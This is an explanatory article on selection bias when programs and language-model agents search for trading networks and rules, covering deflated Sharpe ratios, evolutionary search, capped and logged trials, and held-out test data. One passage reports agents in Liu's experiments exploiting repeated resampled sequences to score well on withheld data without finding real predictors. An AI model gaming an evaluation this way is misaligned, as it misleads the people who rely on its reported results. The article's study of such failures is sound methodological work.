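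The condition on length never changes whether a strategy passes. It uses the same calculation as the deflated Sharpe ratio, with a luck threshold of zero, so any strategy that passes the first condition also passes this one. For the winner with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, it requires about 35 months. The limit of 0.50 on the probability of overfitting is lenient, since a search among worthless networks meets it about half the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest 0.05.

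The team tested the score on 2,000 simulated searches, each with five years of data. Half of the searches contained one genuine strategy. The score ranked a genuine winner above a lucky one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. Every strategy that met the five conditions was genuine, but only about 27% of the genuine winners met them. The deflated Sharpe ratio alone passed 41% of genuine strategies and no worthless ones, so in these simulations the other conditions mainly rejected good strategies. They might be more useful in real markets, where a strategy can depend on a single unusual period.

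The team also tested the score on real stocks, using a plan fixed in advance. They searched for trading rules on data from 2016 to 2018 and followed 352 winners over the next two years. None met all five conditions. The rank correlation with the later Sharpe ratio was 0.013 for the score and 0.006 for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. Most of the rules lost money later, so there was little skill for either measure to detect. The team does not claim that the score predicts returns.

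MinervaScore also cannot correct for versions that a user tried and rejected in separate searches. If someone runs ten searches and keeps the strategy with the highest score, that choice is another source of selection bias.

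## Letting software search for the network

A forecaster working by hand might try a few dozen networks, while a program can try 10,000 in a quarter of an hour. The main problem with the program's search is that it uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. The larger number of candidates matters less, because selection bias grows slowly with that number.

Suppose a program tests 100 independent networks, none with any skill, on the same ten years of data. It reverses the trades of every network that lost money, then combines all 100 into one portfolio. After the reversals, the networks' average Sharpe ratio is about 0.25. Combining 100 independent strategies cuts volatility to a tenth, so the portfolio's ratio over those ten years is about 2.5, even though its expected ratio in later years is zero. A correction for the 101 candidates scored (the 100 networks and the portfolio) would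 subtract only about 0.8. This is too little because the program in effect picked the best of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which networks to reverse.

Few real searches use past scores so efficiently, but any program that builds on networks that scored well does so to some extent. Its later candidates depend on earlier scores, so there is no fixed list of candidates to correct for.

### Evolving a network

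Evolutionary search builds on earlier scores by design. The small recurrent networks that came first in the comparison by Chang and Lyu came from a program called EXAMM, which works like this:

1. Start with minimal networks that connect the inputs directly to the forecast.
2. Copy a network and change it at random, for example by adding a unit, removing one, or adding a connection that reaches back up to ten days. In 30% of cases, combine two networks instead.
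3. Train the new network for ten passes through the training data and measure its squared error in the validation year.
4. If it beats the worst network in its group, let it take that network's place.
5. Repeat until the program has produced 10,000 networks.

The program keeps ten groups of up to ten networks each, and the groups evolve mostly separately. If a group stops improving, the program replaces its networks with descendants of the best networks in other groups. The final networks had 66 weights on average.

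Chang and Lyu ran the competing models, which had between 194 and 817,153 parameters, at their published default settings. They also left EXAMM's settings at their defaults, but the comparison was still uneven because the search had 10,000 chances to find a design that suited the validation year, while each competing model had one. Xue cites two 2026 studies in which the differences between forecasting architectures largely disappeared when all had the same tuning budget. The results therefore show that the search found useful networks, but not that small recurrent networks are better than large networks of other types.

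For the 2022 test, Chang and Lyu trained networks on data up to 2020 and used 2021 for validation. They moved each period forward by a year for the 2023 test and by another year for the 2024 test. The evolution did not use the test years, so a network that won in validation by luck had no advantage in the test.

The test years protect less against choices the researchers made themselves. Chang and Lyu tried three ways of arranging the data from many stocks and adopted the one that worked best for the evolved networks in 2022 and 2023. They used it for every model in the main comparison, which used new groups of companies but included the same two years, so only 2024 was new. In 2024 the evolved networks returned 8.5% after costs, compared with 6.8% for holding the stocks and 6.2% for the best competing method. In 2022 they returned 15.5% while the stocks lost 10%.

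The results for the test years are also subject to survivorship bias, because Chang and Lyu chose companies that are in the S&P 500 today and have at least 20 years of history. They advise readers to compare the models' returns with each other rather than rely on the size of the returns. After adjustment for market movements and short-term reversals, the evolved networks earned 10.6% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 20.3%. Chang and Lyu point out that this does not show that the networks beat their closest rivals.

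### A claim to be free of data snooping

An earlier evolutionary study, *Adaptive Evolutionary Neural Networks for Forecasting and Trading* (Sermpinis, Verousis and Theofilatos), makes the much stronger claim that its method is free of data-snooping bias. It forecasts the daily returns of three funds that track US share indices, with test periods in 2009–2010 and 2011–2012.

Their program represents each candidate as a string of numbers. These set the size of the hidden layer, the learning rate and other settings, and determine which of 180 possible inputs the network uses. To create a new candidate, the program picks three existing ones at random and calculates

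$$V = X_1 + F\,(X_2 - X_3)$$

where *F* is a random number, usually around 0.5. If the three have hidden-layer values of 6.2, 9.0 and 5.0, and *F* is 0.5, the new value is 8.2, which the program rounds to eight units. It then mixes the new string with an existing candidate's and keeps the result only if it scores higher on

$$\text{fitness} = \text{annual return} - 10 \times \text{typical error} - 0.001 \times \text{number of inputs}$$

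The program refits every three months, and each time it can evaluate about 3,000 networks, with 30 candidates in each of up to 100 rounds.

The argument for the claim is that the program optimizes the inputs, structure and settings in a single procedure, so nobody has to find them by trial and error. This removes a human forecaster's undocumented tinkering and lets anyone rerun the procedure. But scoring 3,000 networks on the same returns is still data snooping, which means reusing data to choose a model.

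The paper's own results allow a check. If evolution prevented the bias, the evolved networks' returns should fall less on later data than those of networks tuned by hand. These are averages over the three funds and two test periods:

| Network | Yearly return in the data used to build it | Yearly return on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, tuned by hand | 25.1% | 12.2% |
| Feed-forward, evolved | 29.0% | 12.8% |
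| Wavelet, tuned by hand | 29.1% | 14.2% |
| Wavelet, evolved | 29.9% | 15.0% |

The evolved feed-forward network's return fell by 16 percentage points and the hand-tuned one's by 13. Both wavelet networks, which use wave-shaped functions in their hidden units, had their returns fall by 15 points. Changing markets may explain part of these declines, but evolution did not make them smaller.

Sermpinis and colleagues also applied Hansen's test to the later data, using a strategy of holding the fund as the benchmark. When they included only the two evolved networks and three simple models, the p-values ranged from 0.024 to 0.044, which they took as evidence that the evolved networks were free of the bias. When they included all nine models they had tried, the p-values ranged from 0.134 to 0.241. The second set is the right one because it covers the whole search. The uncorrected p-values are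 also puzzling. For the fund tracking the New York Stock Exchange in 2009–2010, the evolved wavelet network had the best trading record of all nine models, so its uncorrected p-value should be the same in both groups, but the paper gives 0.015 for one and 0.005 for the other.

### Agents that revise their own models

A language-model agent can propose changes by reasoning instead of mutating networks at random. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs networks for forecasting US stocks. It changes one part of a network's configuration at a time, such as a layer or the learning rate. A separate program trains the network and returns a validation score, which the agent records and uses in its next proposal. The agent cannot edit the data, the split or the scoring code, and it never sees results from 2021 to 2025. In those years the chosen network's forecasts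 had a correlation of 0.084 with returns, compared with 0.061 for the strongest rival. The trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of up to 2.50, or about 2.0 when every setting was chosen using only earlier data, which is closer to what an investor could have achieved.

Reasoned proposals do not remove selection bias. Xue argues that keeping whichever written rule has the lowest validation error creates the same bias as keeping the best of many settings. In one experiment, a program searched 120 rules for forecasting artificial series. The selected rule had a squared error of 0.02 on data like those used to choose it, but 0.61 after the relationships between the inputs changed.

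Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, show most clearly what selection can achieve. Their agents searched for formulas rather than networks to rank the smaller Chinese companies in the CSI 1000 index, and built 852 portfolios. The researchers ranked the portfolios by Sharpe ratio in a test period, then measured their performance in a final period that no agent had seen.

| Portfolios | Median Sharpe ratio in the final period | Share with a positive ratio |
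|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Top 10 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Top 20 | 0.71 | 80% |
| All 852 | −0.23 | 42% |

Li and colleagues warn that the 0.71 comes from picking 20 portfolios out of 852, and that correcting for the breadth of the search would lower it. This warning applies more to the test period, in which the top 20 had ratios between 1.50 and 1.98. If 852 independent portfolios had no skill, the best would be expected to reach about 1.36 in that period. The ranking did not use final-period returns, so luck in the test period does not carry over to the 0.71.

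There are other reasons for caution. The paper's headline figure is for the top 20 portfolios, the group size with the highest result of the three, but if the ranking were precise, the top five would have done better. The figure for the top-ranked portfolio alone was only 0.25. Across all 852 portfolios, the rank correlation between the two periods was 0.19, so the ranking helped to avoid the worst portfolios but was poor at finding the best. The 20 portfolios also came from one run of the search and may all have been lucky together. The figures leave out trading costs, which can be high for shares in small companies.

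### Logging and capping the search

A major advantage of automating the search is that a program can record every trial. People forget the versions they abandoned, or don't think of them as trials.

*What survives honest evaluation?* shows how much a complete record of trials can matter. In its main experiment, a language model proposed 100 trading strategies based on price and volume indicators, and the log ended with 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, and would have passed easily if it had been the only trial. Counting all the logged trials raised the luck threshold to 1.21, which left a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the usual pass mark of 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.67 for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

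A count of 102 logged trials still understates how much luck can improve the results of a program that learns from its scores, as the example with 101 candidates shows. Rerunning the whole search on returns without a signal is safer, but a search that uses language models needs many reruns because the models do not always reach the same result. When Liu ran three commercial agents three times each on the same datasets, the three runs agreed only 70% to 85% of the time on whether returns were predictable.

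Setting the number of trials in advance also helps. A program that stops when the validation score looks good is more likely to stop on a lucky score. *AutoScientist-Quant* (2026) describes an agent that decides how much computing to use while it is running. This may save computing, but it makes the size of the search depend on the results.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) takes the opposite approach. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed format, and ordinary code tests them. Each search has a fixed budget, such as 50 trials, and the code rejects near-copies of earlier ideas before they use up a trial. At most three candidates go on to validation. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can delete a failed trial unnoticed.

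Zhang reports the results of about two dozen campaigns on options, shares, cryptocurrencies and prediction markets, none of which was mainly a search for a neural network. Nearly all failed. Only two findings met the standards set in advance: stocks with a large share of trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse afterwards, and the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. The campaign that produced the second finding had instead set out to test whether such price moves continue.

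A budget for each run does not limit the total search. The best-looking options rule in Zhang's report came from the language model's thirteenth run. A count of the total search therefore has to include the earlier runs and any changes people made to the program between runs.

### Keeping the final data out of reach

That options rule shows why the last stretch of data must be kept unseen until the final test. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period and 3.34 in validation. Zhang's system allows only one test on the final data and writes a permanent record before opening them, so the test can't be repeated even if it crashes halfway through. In the final six months the ratio was 0.26, and the system rejected the rule. Half a year is too short to prove the rule worthless, since the standard error of the ratio is about 1.4, but anyone who had relied on the validation result would have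 expected a much higher ratio than the rule achieved.

Preventing an agent from seeing the final data is safer than telling it not to look. *What survives honest evaluation?* therefore lets its agent choose only from inputs that contain no future data. To show why this matters, the study deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return, and that strategy had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

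An agent can also exploit flaws nobody knew about. In some of Liu's experiments, the artificial returns came from resampling a limited set of real values, so the same sequences appeared more than once. Some agents built models that recognized a repeated sequence and forecast what had followed it before. The sequences recurred in the withheld data too, so these models could do well there without finding a real predictor.

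Language models may also have memorized data from the final years during their own training. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites evidence that trading agents' Sharpe ratios fall by 51% to 62% after the model's knowledge cutoff.

A program applies its checks consistently, but a person still has to notice which checks are missing. Zhang lists other errors that the system's checks missed at first. One options strategy passed every validation check, but 56% of its profit came from the market rising. In a search of 232 rules for trading funds, the four that passed the first stage included both buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise. Holding the funds was profitable in that period whether they had just risen or fallen.

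### Measuring what the rules reject

A system that rejects nearly everything may be careful, or it may be unable to recognize a good strategy. Zhang's campaigns don't show which is true, because nobody knows how many of the rejected ideas were sound.

In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) planted real signals in artificial returns so that the truly profitable strategies were known in advance. Each simulation had 40 strategies, five of them truly profitable, and about 15 months of data for choosing among them. The admission rule required a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, profits in at least three of four sub-periods, a profit even without the five best days, and enough observations. It adopted the best strategy that passed, if any did. Zheng ran 400 simulations for each signal strength.

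| True Sharpe ratio of the planted strategies | How often the top scorer was worthless | How often the rule adopted a strategy | Share of adopted strategies that were worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.3 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A rule can make fewer mistakes just by adopting fewer strategies. Zheng therefore compared the admission rule with a random rule that adopted the top scorer equally often, whatever its record. At a true ratio of 1.3, the admission rule adopted about 19 strategies, none of them worthless, whereas the random rule would pick four or five worthless ones on average. The strategies' records therefore helped the admission rule avoid worthless ones. At a ratio of 0.6, it adopted only about seven, too few to show that it beat chance, although the paper describes the rule as eliminating false discoveries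 when signals are weak.

The rule adopted nothing in 95% of simulations, even when five strategies were available that each had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.3. For strong signals, the rule was unnecessary because the top-scoring strategy was almost always a real one. Simulations based on Chinese exchange-traded funds gave similar results, with adoption rates of 1% to 7% for weak signals.

In an early version of those simulations, the rule rejected every planted signal, even very strong ones. Zheng had applied the checks to total returns, so the market's daily volatility of 2.1%, three times the strategies' own 0.7%, cut the test statistics to about a third of their proper size. Once Zheng subtracted the market's return, the rule found a true signal in 98% of simulations with the strongest signals. Without planted signals, it would have looked as if the search had found nothing.

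Withholding data from an agent also means missing some signals. Liu replaced the agents' own verdicts with a Clark-West test on 360 withheld months. False positives fell to 5% or less, but the test detected only 25% to 28% of the real predictors. Claude Opus 5.5 had detected 45% when instructed to count every model, but it had about twice as many months to examine. A forecaster can estimate this loss before using any real returns by planting signals of a realistic size in artificial returns and counting how many the complete procedure finds.
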